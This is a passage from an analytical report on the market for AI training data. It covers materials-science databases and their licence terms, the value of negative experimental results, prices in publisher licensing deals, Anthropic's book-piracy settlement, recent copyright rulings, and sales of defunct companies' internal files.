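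Sellers also do not guarantee accuracy. FIZ Karlsruhe, which owns ICSD, gives no warranty in its *General Terms and Conditions* (2021) that the contents are accurate or complete. It runs plausibility checks and comments on faults, but customers must examine results critically before using them. If faulty information is unusable, FIZ Karlsruhe will try to correct it, and the customer can claim limited compensation after two failed attempts.

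The best sign of a premium is that MPDS charges for most of its measurements but gives away all the data it has calculated or predicted by machine learning. It evidently expects customers to pay for measured values but not for calculated ones. In *Curated materials data at the MPDS worth of ~100*, an announcement inviting researchers to try the platform, Blokhin argues that people can trust materials data only after extensive curation, and that other databases contain almost no experimental results.

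Charging for measured data doesn't establish that customers are paying for accuracy, because measurements are also scarcer and cost more to collect than calculated data. ICSD charges for some calculated data too. It includes more than 35,000 theoretical structures that editors selected from peer-reviewed publications, according to FIZ Karlsruhe's *A reason to celebrate* (2026), so customers are partly buying the editors' work. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre's *Access Structures Terms of Use* explains that subscriptions to ICSD and the centre's own database pay for maintaining them and for letting scientists deposit new structures free of charge. This is closer to sharing a cost of production than to paying for measured quality.

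Curation doesn't remove every error either. In a programming example, MPDS tells users to delete band gaps that are negative or above 20 electronvolts because they are "probably wrongly reported". A band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, so the allowed range is easy to state. This check takes little effort, but it would miss a band gap reported as 3 electronvolts when the true value was 2.

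### Reading the data and training on it

Most of the published prices are for people who look up records. The 2021 terms for ICSD forbid automatic downloading and text mining unless the law requires FIZ Karlsruhe to allow them. The terms also limit a department or campus to 20,000 downloaded records, less than 8% of the database. A developer that wants to train on the whole database would have to negotiate, and the price of automated access is given "upon request".

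DECHEMA, a German chemical-engineering society, explicitly prohibits customers from training AI models on downloaded material, but offers special contracts to those who want to (*Online Databases*, 2025). Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) has stopped selling licences for AtomWork-Adv, a searchable database with 568,195 property records, and will close the website on 15 September 2027. NIMS will sell the data through a programming interface instead, with terms available on enquiry.

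So a premium for training use may exist, but only in private contracts. Some databases also overlap, because AtomWork, SpringerMaterials and the Powder Diffraction File all draw on the Pauling File. A developer that licensed two of them could pay twice for the same measurement and mistake the two copies for independent confirmation.

### Marketplaces without recorded sales

The European Union has funded several attempts to bring many sellers together. The Virtual Materials Marketplace put a public demonstration online before its funding ended in June 2022 (CORDIS's *Virtual Materials Market Place (VIMMP)*). A sister project, MarketPlace, had a budget of €9.2 million and opened to the public in June 2023, the project's last month. Its members were then about to register a non-profit association to run it (CORDIS's *Materials Modelling Marketplace for Increased Industrial Innovation*). Both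 offered simulation software, training and expert advice as well as data.

A third project, DOME 4.0, focused more on data and aimed to gather the critical mass of users that individual marketplaces had not achieved. CORDIS's *Digital Open Marketplace Ecosystem 4.0* describes nine demonstrations of trade between businesses and a finished platform that the team showed to European Commission representatives in December 2024. None of the three final summaries reports any sales, prices or revenue.

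Japan's Advanced Research Infrastructure for Materials and Nanotechnology (ARIM) covers about 1,200 instruments in shared laboratories at 26 institutions, according to Matsunami, in *Design and Operation of Data Catalog for Promoting Data Sharing*. If the instruments' users agree, ARIM stores their results in a common format and offers them to others. It began a free trial in December 2023 and planned to charge licence fees from fiscal 2025, but the paper gives no sales figure.

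Storage figures are easier to find. The system that NIMS built to organise such results held over 16,000 datasets and three million files by January 2026, according to Asia Research News' *Building the data infrastructure for next-generation materials science*. These totals don't show whether any of the data was sold. In the presentation *マテリアル分野におけるデータ基盤*, NIMS division head 出村 (2026) describes the national programme as only now moving from accumulating data to using it.

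Private contracts may hide some trade, but open marketplaces have probably sold little, for two reasons. First, experiments vary so much that few datasets are alike enough for buyers to compare their prices. The NIMS system has more than 1,900 templates for different kinds of experiment, or one for about every eight datasets. Second, owners of valuable results often prefer to keep them. A manufacturer that discovers a lighter alloy, for example, would usually earn more by selling the alloy than the measurements. At the National Academies workshop, the astronomer Josh Peek said astronomers share data easily partly because most of it has no commercial value.

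### Data made to order

Companies can also share the cost of new measurements. Europe's Accelerated Metallurgy project ran from 2011 to 2016 with €21 million and 32 partners from industry and universities. It produced more than 2,000 physical specimens and nearly 15,000 simulated alloys. All the partners could see the full results, which they kept confidential.

Dividing the whole budget by 2,000 specimens gives about €10,500 each, which overstates the cost of a specimen because the budget also covered simulations and new methods. A single industrial licence for ICSD works out at just over one cent a year per structure. ICSD's customers share the cost of curating results that other people paid to produce, while the alloy partners paid for experiments that nobody had done and that their competitors couldn't see. The partners also controlled the metadata and standardised it so that results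 from different laboratories were comparable.

### The missing failures

Laboratories rarely publish experiments that didn't work. Suppose chemists try a recipe 100 times at 700 °C and succeed 20 times, then try it 20 times at 900 °C and succeed 16 times. If they publish only the successes, a model trained on the results gets 20 examples at 700 °C and 16 at 900 °C, and may favour the lower temperature. With the failures included, it can learn that the success rates are 20% and 80%. Checking the published records wouldn't reveal the problem, because all 36 are accurate.

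An early study suggested that records of failed experiments are useful training data. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), in *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, trained a model on a laboratory's archived notebooks, including failed attempts to grow crystals. The recipes it recommended for untested ingredients worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for recipes based on chemists' intuition. However, this comparison doesn't isolate how much the failed attempts contributed.

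Toniato and colleagues (2025) tested the value of failures more directly in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on both successful and unsuccessful chemical reactions. The model performed well with as few as 20 successes when they supplied at least 40 times as many failures. These numbers come from chemical reactions and may not carry over to alloys or crystals.

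For a buyer in that position, the 800 failures could be the most valuable part of the dataset. A seller paid per successful result would have no reason to include them, and a seller paid for every result could run hundreds of experiments that were certain to fail. Paying a laboratory to carry out an agreed plan and report every outcome avoids both problems.

### Buying data or building laboratories

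AI developers in this field have relied heavily on free data. Microsoft used the Materials Project, a free database, to train MatterGen, which designs inorganic materials. Google DeepMind used it to train early versions of GNoME, which predicts the stability of crystals, and later contributed nearly 400,000 new compounds to it. Anubhav Jain, the project's associate director, says that many machine-learning companies, both start-ups and established firms, train models on its data. Companies also hire people who know how to use the data. Brian Storey of Toyota Research Institute says scientists trained at the Materials Project lead almost every industrial effort to discover materials with AI.

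Some developers are building laboratories to produce data that nobody has published. Periodic Labs, a start-up founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, launched in 2025 with $300 million to build automated laboratories, and gave the shortage of published negative results as one reason. Berkeley Lab has run a similar public facility, the A-Lab, since 2023. Its AI-guided robots make materials predicted by the Materials Project.

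A developer that owns a laboratory controls the metadata, has a complete record of failures, and can choose each experiment after seeing the last result. But a laboratory costs far more than a licence, so owning one makes most sense for a company that will run many experiments or hopes to profit from the materials themselves. A small firm that needs a few hundred reliable measurements would do better to license them or pay an existing laboratory to make them.

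## Licences and court settlements: does lawful origin raise the price?

A laboratory that wants the crystal structures in ICSD has to pay for them, because the database's owner controls access. Anyone can buy a novel or read a newspaper's website, but developers and copyright owners disagree about whether training a model on that text also requires permission. When a developer does pay, the payment may cover that permission, but it may also cover access to private text, a supply of new articles, exclusivity or the end of a lawsuit, so it is hard to tell from the total how much lawful origin alone is worth.

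### What the public record covers

Most prices are secret. Jia and colleagues found no public amount for 57 of the 73 deals they collected. Fifteen of the others add up to $677.3 million, using the low end of any reported range. The remaining deal, one of six that give creators a share, has a public figure of $2,500. That equals an author's half of one HarperCollins licence, so it is probably the payment for a single book, not the deal's total.

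A few large companies dominate the known deals. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73, and its contract with News Corp, at about $250 million, equals more than a third of the disclosed total.

A buyer can get a valid licence without any payment reaching the people who made the data. In the shorter list by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, the original creators get paid in 7 of 24 major deals. They think individuals are mostly too small for the labs to deal with. They credit union pressure for an exception at Le Monde, whose journalists get 25% of the paper's AI revenue. Reddit disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, and none of the money went to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

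Two trackers cover more recent deals. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive, had logged 99 by September 2026, according to *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026). *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks both lawsuits and licences, and had listed around a dozen claims against OpenAI by June.

### Reported prices

The prices below come mostly from Quartz and from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Many originate in press reports, and few of the contracts are public.

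| Seller or material | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13 million a year |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | $5–10 million a year |
| Wiley (academic books and journals) | Undisclosed | $23 million, then $21 million |
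| HarperCollins books | Undisclosed | $5,000 a title |
| Video | Various | $1–4 a minute |
| Independent music | Various | €0.30–2 a track |
| Stock images | Various | A few cents each |
| Personal data pooled through Vana | Various | A few dollars a person |

The headline figures for licences aren't always entirely cash. News Corp receives part of its payment as credit for using OpenAI's models, which costs OpenAI less than the same amount in cash.

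A book of 130,000 tokens at $5,000 costs about $38 per thousand tokens. At that rate, a training set of 10 trillion tokens would cost $385 billion, so developers clearly can't be paying close to that rate for most of their text.

The $38 per thousand tokens is also a poor measure of quality. HarperCollins licenses every title at the same price, so a book half as long costs $77 per thousand tokens and one twice as long costs $19, however good they are. The problem is more obvious with video, because a company that trains a video model is mainly paying for the pictures. A minute of someone talking contains about 200 tokens of speech, so a price of $1–4 a minute works out at $5–20 per thousand tokens, even though most of what the company is buying isn't speech.

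Costs don't explain the prices of archives either, since licensing material that already exists is almost pure profit, or "gravy", as Kelly calls it. News Corp could have accepted far less than $50 million a year and still made a profit, and OpenAI might have been willing to pay far more. The price probably depended heavily on what each side expected to happen without an agreement, which for many publishers was a lawsuit.

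### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

In July 2026 a federal judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners had filed claims for about 91% of them, according to AP (2026). The judge rejected objections that the payment was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

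The settlement followed the June 2025 ruling by Judge William Alsup, who allowed Anthropic to scan purchased books but not to keep pirated ones. He also found that training on the books was fair use, so the $3,000 is not a fee for training. Under the ruling, Anthropic could have lawfully trained on the same text if it had bought the books first.

The settlement amount makes more sense as the cost of avoiding a trial. US law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. None of these figures depends on how much a book improved a model.

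The settlement also paid only for books whose owners had registered the copyright with the US Copyright Office in time. Suppose Anthropic downloaded two equally good novels and trained on both, but only one had a valid registration. The owner of that novel would be due about $3,000, and the owner of the other would get nothing.

### What a lawful copy costs

A used book is far cheaper than either a settlement or a licence. No public source gives Anthropic's exact cost per book, but its reported spending of tens of millions of dollars on millions of books suggests roughly $10 each, although the true figure could be a few dollars or a few tens of dollars. Applying each price to the books in the settlement gives:

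| Way of obtaining 482,000 books | Per book | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning used copies | About $10 | About $5 million |
| Settling after piracy | About $3,000 | About $1.5 billion |
| Licensing at the HarperCollins price | $5,000 | About $2.4 billion |

So by skipping a purchase that would have cost around $5 million, Anthropic ended up paying about 300 times as much.

The scanned copy is lawful too, at least under Alsup's ruling, so the difference between $10 and $5,000 is not a premium for lawful origin. The licence adds the owner's permission, which protects the buyer if another court disagrees with him. The HarperCollins deal became public in late 2024, before his ruling. A developer that signed at the time couldn't know that a court would accept scanning, so some of the $5,000 may have been insurance against a risk that later became smaller.

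Some data, such as Reddit's private data feed or tomorrow's newspaper, has no second-hand market, so its sellers can charge for access whether or not training requires permission.

### How courts have ruled

Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and some may reject his reasoning. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported that American courts had not settled the question by 5 November 2026.

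Two days after Alsup ruled, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour. He suggested that authors might win a similar case with better evidence that machine-written books were displacing theirs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that each decision depended on the evidence in that case.

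Both judges rejected the authors' argument that unlicensed training harmed them by depriving them of licence fees, an argument that matters a great deal for prices. A developer owes a fee only if it needs permission, which is what the court has to decide. Copyright owners can reply that dozens of companies now pay for licences, so unlicensed copying damages a real market. Developers can say that these payments don't prove a licence is required, since a company might pay simply because a licence costs less than a lawsuit.

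On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the first American appeals court to consider the question, upheld Thomson Reuters' copyright victory over Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up. Ross had built an AI search tool with material derived from the headnotes in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Headnotes are editors' summaries of the points of law in a case.

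Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the rights holders' reading of the case on the website of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The developers' best answer is that Ross was building a rival to the product it had learned from, whereas a chatbot trained on a million novels doesn't replace any particular one. The judges also stressed that this was not a generative AI case. Lawyers still expect pending suits to test the reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

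European courts have disagreed as well. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, but Getty had by then dropped its claim about the training. Both were first-instance rulings. EU law lets commercial developers copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't reserved the right. Because this exception depends on how a developer got each work, a record of that is worth more in the EU.

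This uncertainty should affect what developers pay. Suppose a lab already has a copy of a newspaper's archive and thinks there is a 40% chance that a court will require permission to train on it. If losing would cost $20 million, the lab should pay up to $8 million for a licence. A favourable ruling that cut the chance to 10% would lower this to $2 million, and an unfavourable one would raise it, even though the archive itself would be the same.

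### Publishers are selling more than training

Training has become a smaller part of publishers' deals. Kelly says the vast majority of the deals announced in 2024 included training, and that it is now the emphasis in about 40–50%. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. Kelly doesn't think developers have finished buying training data.

The growing part of the licensing market is payment for content that chatbots use in their answers. When someone asks about this morning's news, a chatbot has to look up a recent article because the news is too new to be in its training data. Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, has a deal with Amazon that pays according to use. Reddit has discussed a price that would rise as its posts became more valuable to AI answers. Some deals also bring the seller customers. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI,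 for example, puts a button in the answer that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote.

Usage-based deals don't guarantee much money. ProRata, an AI search company, promises publishers half of its product's revenue, but as far as Kelly knows, it hasn't paid them anything yet.

The shift may have happened because the 2025 rulings made permission to train less valuable. But AI search has also grown, and a lab that has already trained on a newspaper's archive doesn't need to buy it again. We can't tell from the number of deals how much each of these contributed.

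News Corp's contracts show how hard it is to attribute a price to any one benefit. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite its OpenAI deal as an example of exclusivity earning a premium, but they don't measure the premium. News Corp has since agreed to let Meta use its content in AI products for up to $50 million a year, about the same as OpenAI's average payment. Either the exclusivity was limited or Meta was buying something different. If exclusivity had added much to OpenAI's price, Meta would probably have paid less without it.

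Some payments also end a dispute. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. Jia and colleagues link four of their 73 deals to litigation, and other buyers may have signed before anyone sued. But The New York Times licensed its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI. Kelly thinks the Times sued quickly because it already had a $100 million deal with Google and knew what its content was worth.

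### The trade in companies' internal files

Developers have also started to buy the emails, chats and code of companies that are closing. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) explains why with the example of an employee who can't log in. A support ticket records the problem, engineers discuss the cause in a chat, an email contains the solution, and the code archive shows the change that fixed it. An AI agent can learn from the full sequence how people solve such a problem, and the open web has little material like it.

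Sales are growing quickly. Protege, which helps companies prepare internal data for sale, handled at least $100 million of data deals in the first seven or eight months of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

Individual prices vary widely. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto start-up, received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its documents and messages. Landymore reports in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that his broker, SimpleClosure, had processed nearly 100 such sales by April and recovered over $1 million, an average of roughly $10,000 per sale. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the files of Warmly, an AI start-up that HubSpot was buying, but Warmly's founder refused.

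A founder who is closing a company has no other use for its old messages and may accept almost any offer. Warmly, by contrast, had a buyer for the whole business and more to lose from a leak. Nick Heiner of Surge AI says varied, deep conversations can also make one company's chat history worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined. But *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) notes that no company has published tests comparing this kind of data with the alternatives.

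The largest known sale came from the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines. Google won the auction in August with an offer of $10 million for anonymised data, according to Law360's *Google To Pay $10M For Spirit Airlines Data To Help AI Models*. It outbid Mercor, but an auction winner only has to beat the next bidder, so Google may have valued the data at much more than it paid.

Dividing Google's offer by the number of messages would be a mistake, because the offer stayed the same when the reported count rose. Early reports put the archive at about 100 million emails, or 10 cents each if Google was buying nothing else. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) says a court filing released in November raised the count to about 1.9 billion, which would lower the price to half a cent each.

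Resolving the legal objections to Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' data took three months. The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds, and 121 federal lawmakers criticised the sale. Google then agreed to leave out health records, drug-test results, disciplinary files and identity documents. It also promised not to try to identify anyone, and accepted a check of the anonymised data by an independent assessor. The union withdrew its objection, and the judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). Google got fewer records but a stronger right to use them, and the price stayed at $10 million. The stronger right may have added as much value as the missing records took away, or the parties may simply have kept the price from the auction.

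A court's approval is unusually good evidence of a right to sell. Most failed start-ups don't have that approval, and their files often contain information about customers who never agreed to a sale. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, points out that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell data it never had a right to. A buyer of such data might have to delete it, and the seller may no longer exist to give a refund.

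Rights to code should be easier to clear when the developer who wrote it can agree to the sale. In June, Google invited some Android developers to share their apps' code under a non-exclusive licence. Its offers are not public, so they can't be compared with the prices of defunct companies' code.

### Looking for a premium for clean title

Anthropic's purchases of books it had already pirated come closest to isolating a premium for lawful origin. The company spent roughly $10 a copy, partly because of its legal worries about piracy. It wasn't paying for access to the text, the books were neither exclusive nor new, and buying them from dealers didn't settle any lawsuit. The purchases are good evidence that a developer will pay something for lawful origin alone.

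Anthropic's spending on used books is weaker evidence of how much lawful origin raises the price than of whether it does. The used-book trade set the price, and Anthropic might have been willing to pay ten times as much. Anthropic may also have been paying partly for better text, since a new scan can have fewer errors than a pirated file.

The $3,000 settlement shows that using unlawfully obtained copies can be very expensive, but not that lawful origin raises the market price. Avoiding a $3,000 liability is worth up to $3,000 to a buyer, but the buyer won't pay a bookseller that much if another sells a lawful copy for $10. Competition between sellers can therefore keep lawful copies cheap even when the penalty for using unlawful ones is very large. Only the owner of the sole lawful source, such as a private archive, can hope to charge most of what avoiding the risk is worth to the buyer.

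The publishers' licences can't show whether lawful origin raises the price, because their prices combine permission with new articles, the right to use material in AI answers and sometimes the settlement of a dispute. A seller could separate these by offering several developers the same archive at two prices, one with an indemnity against copyright claims and one without. One could also compare the prices of otherwise identical licences renewed before and after a major ruling, such as the Third Circuit's in September. Outsiders would need to see the contracts to do this, and even the amounts are missing from more than three quarters of the deals that Jia and colleagues found.
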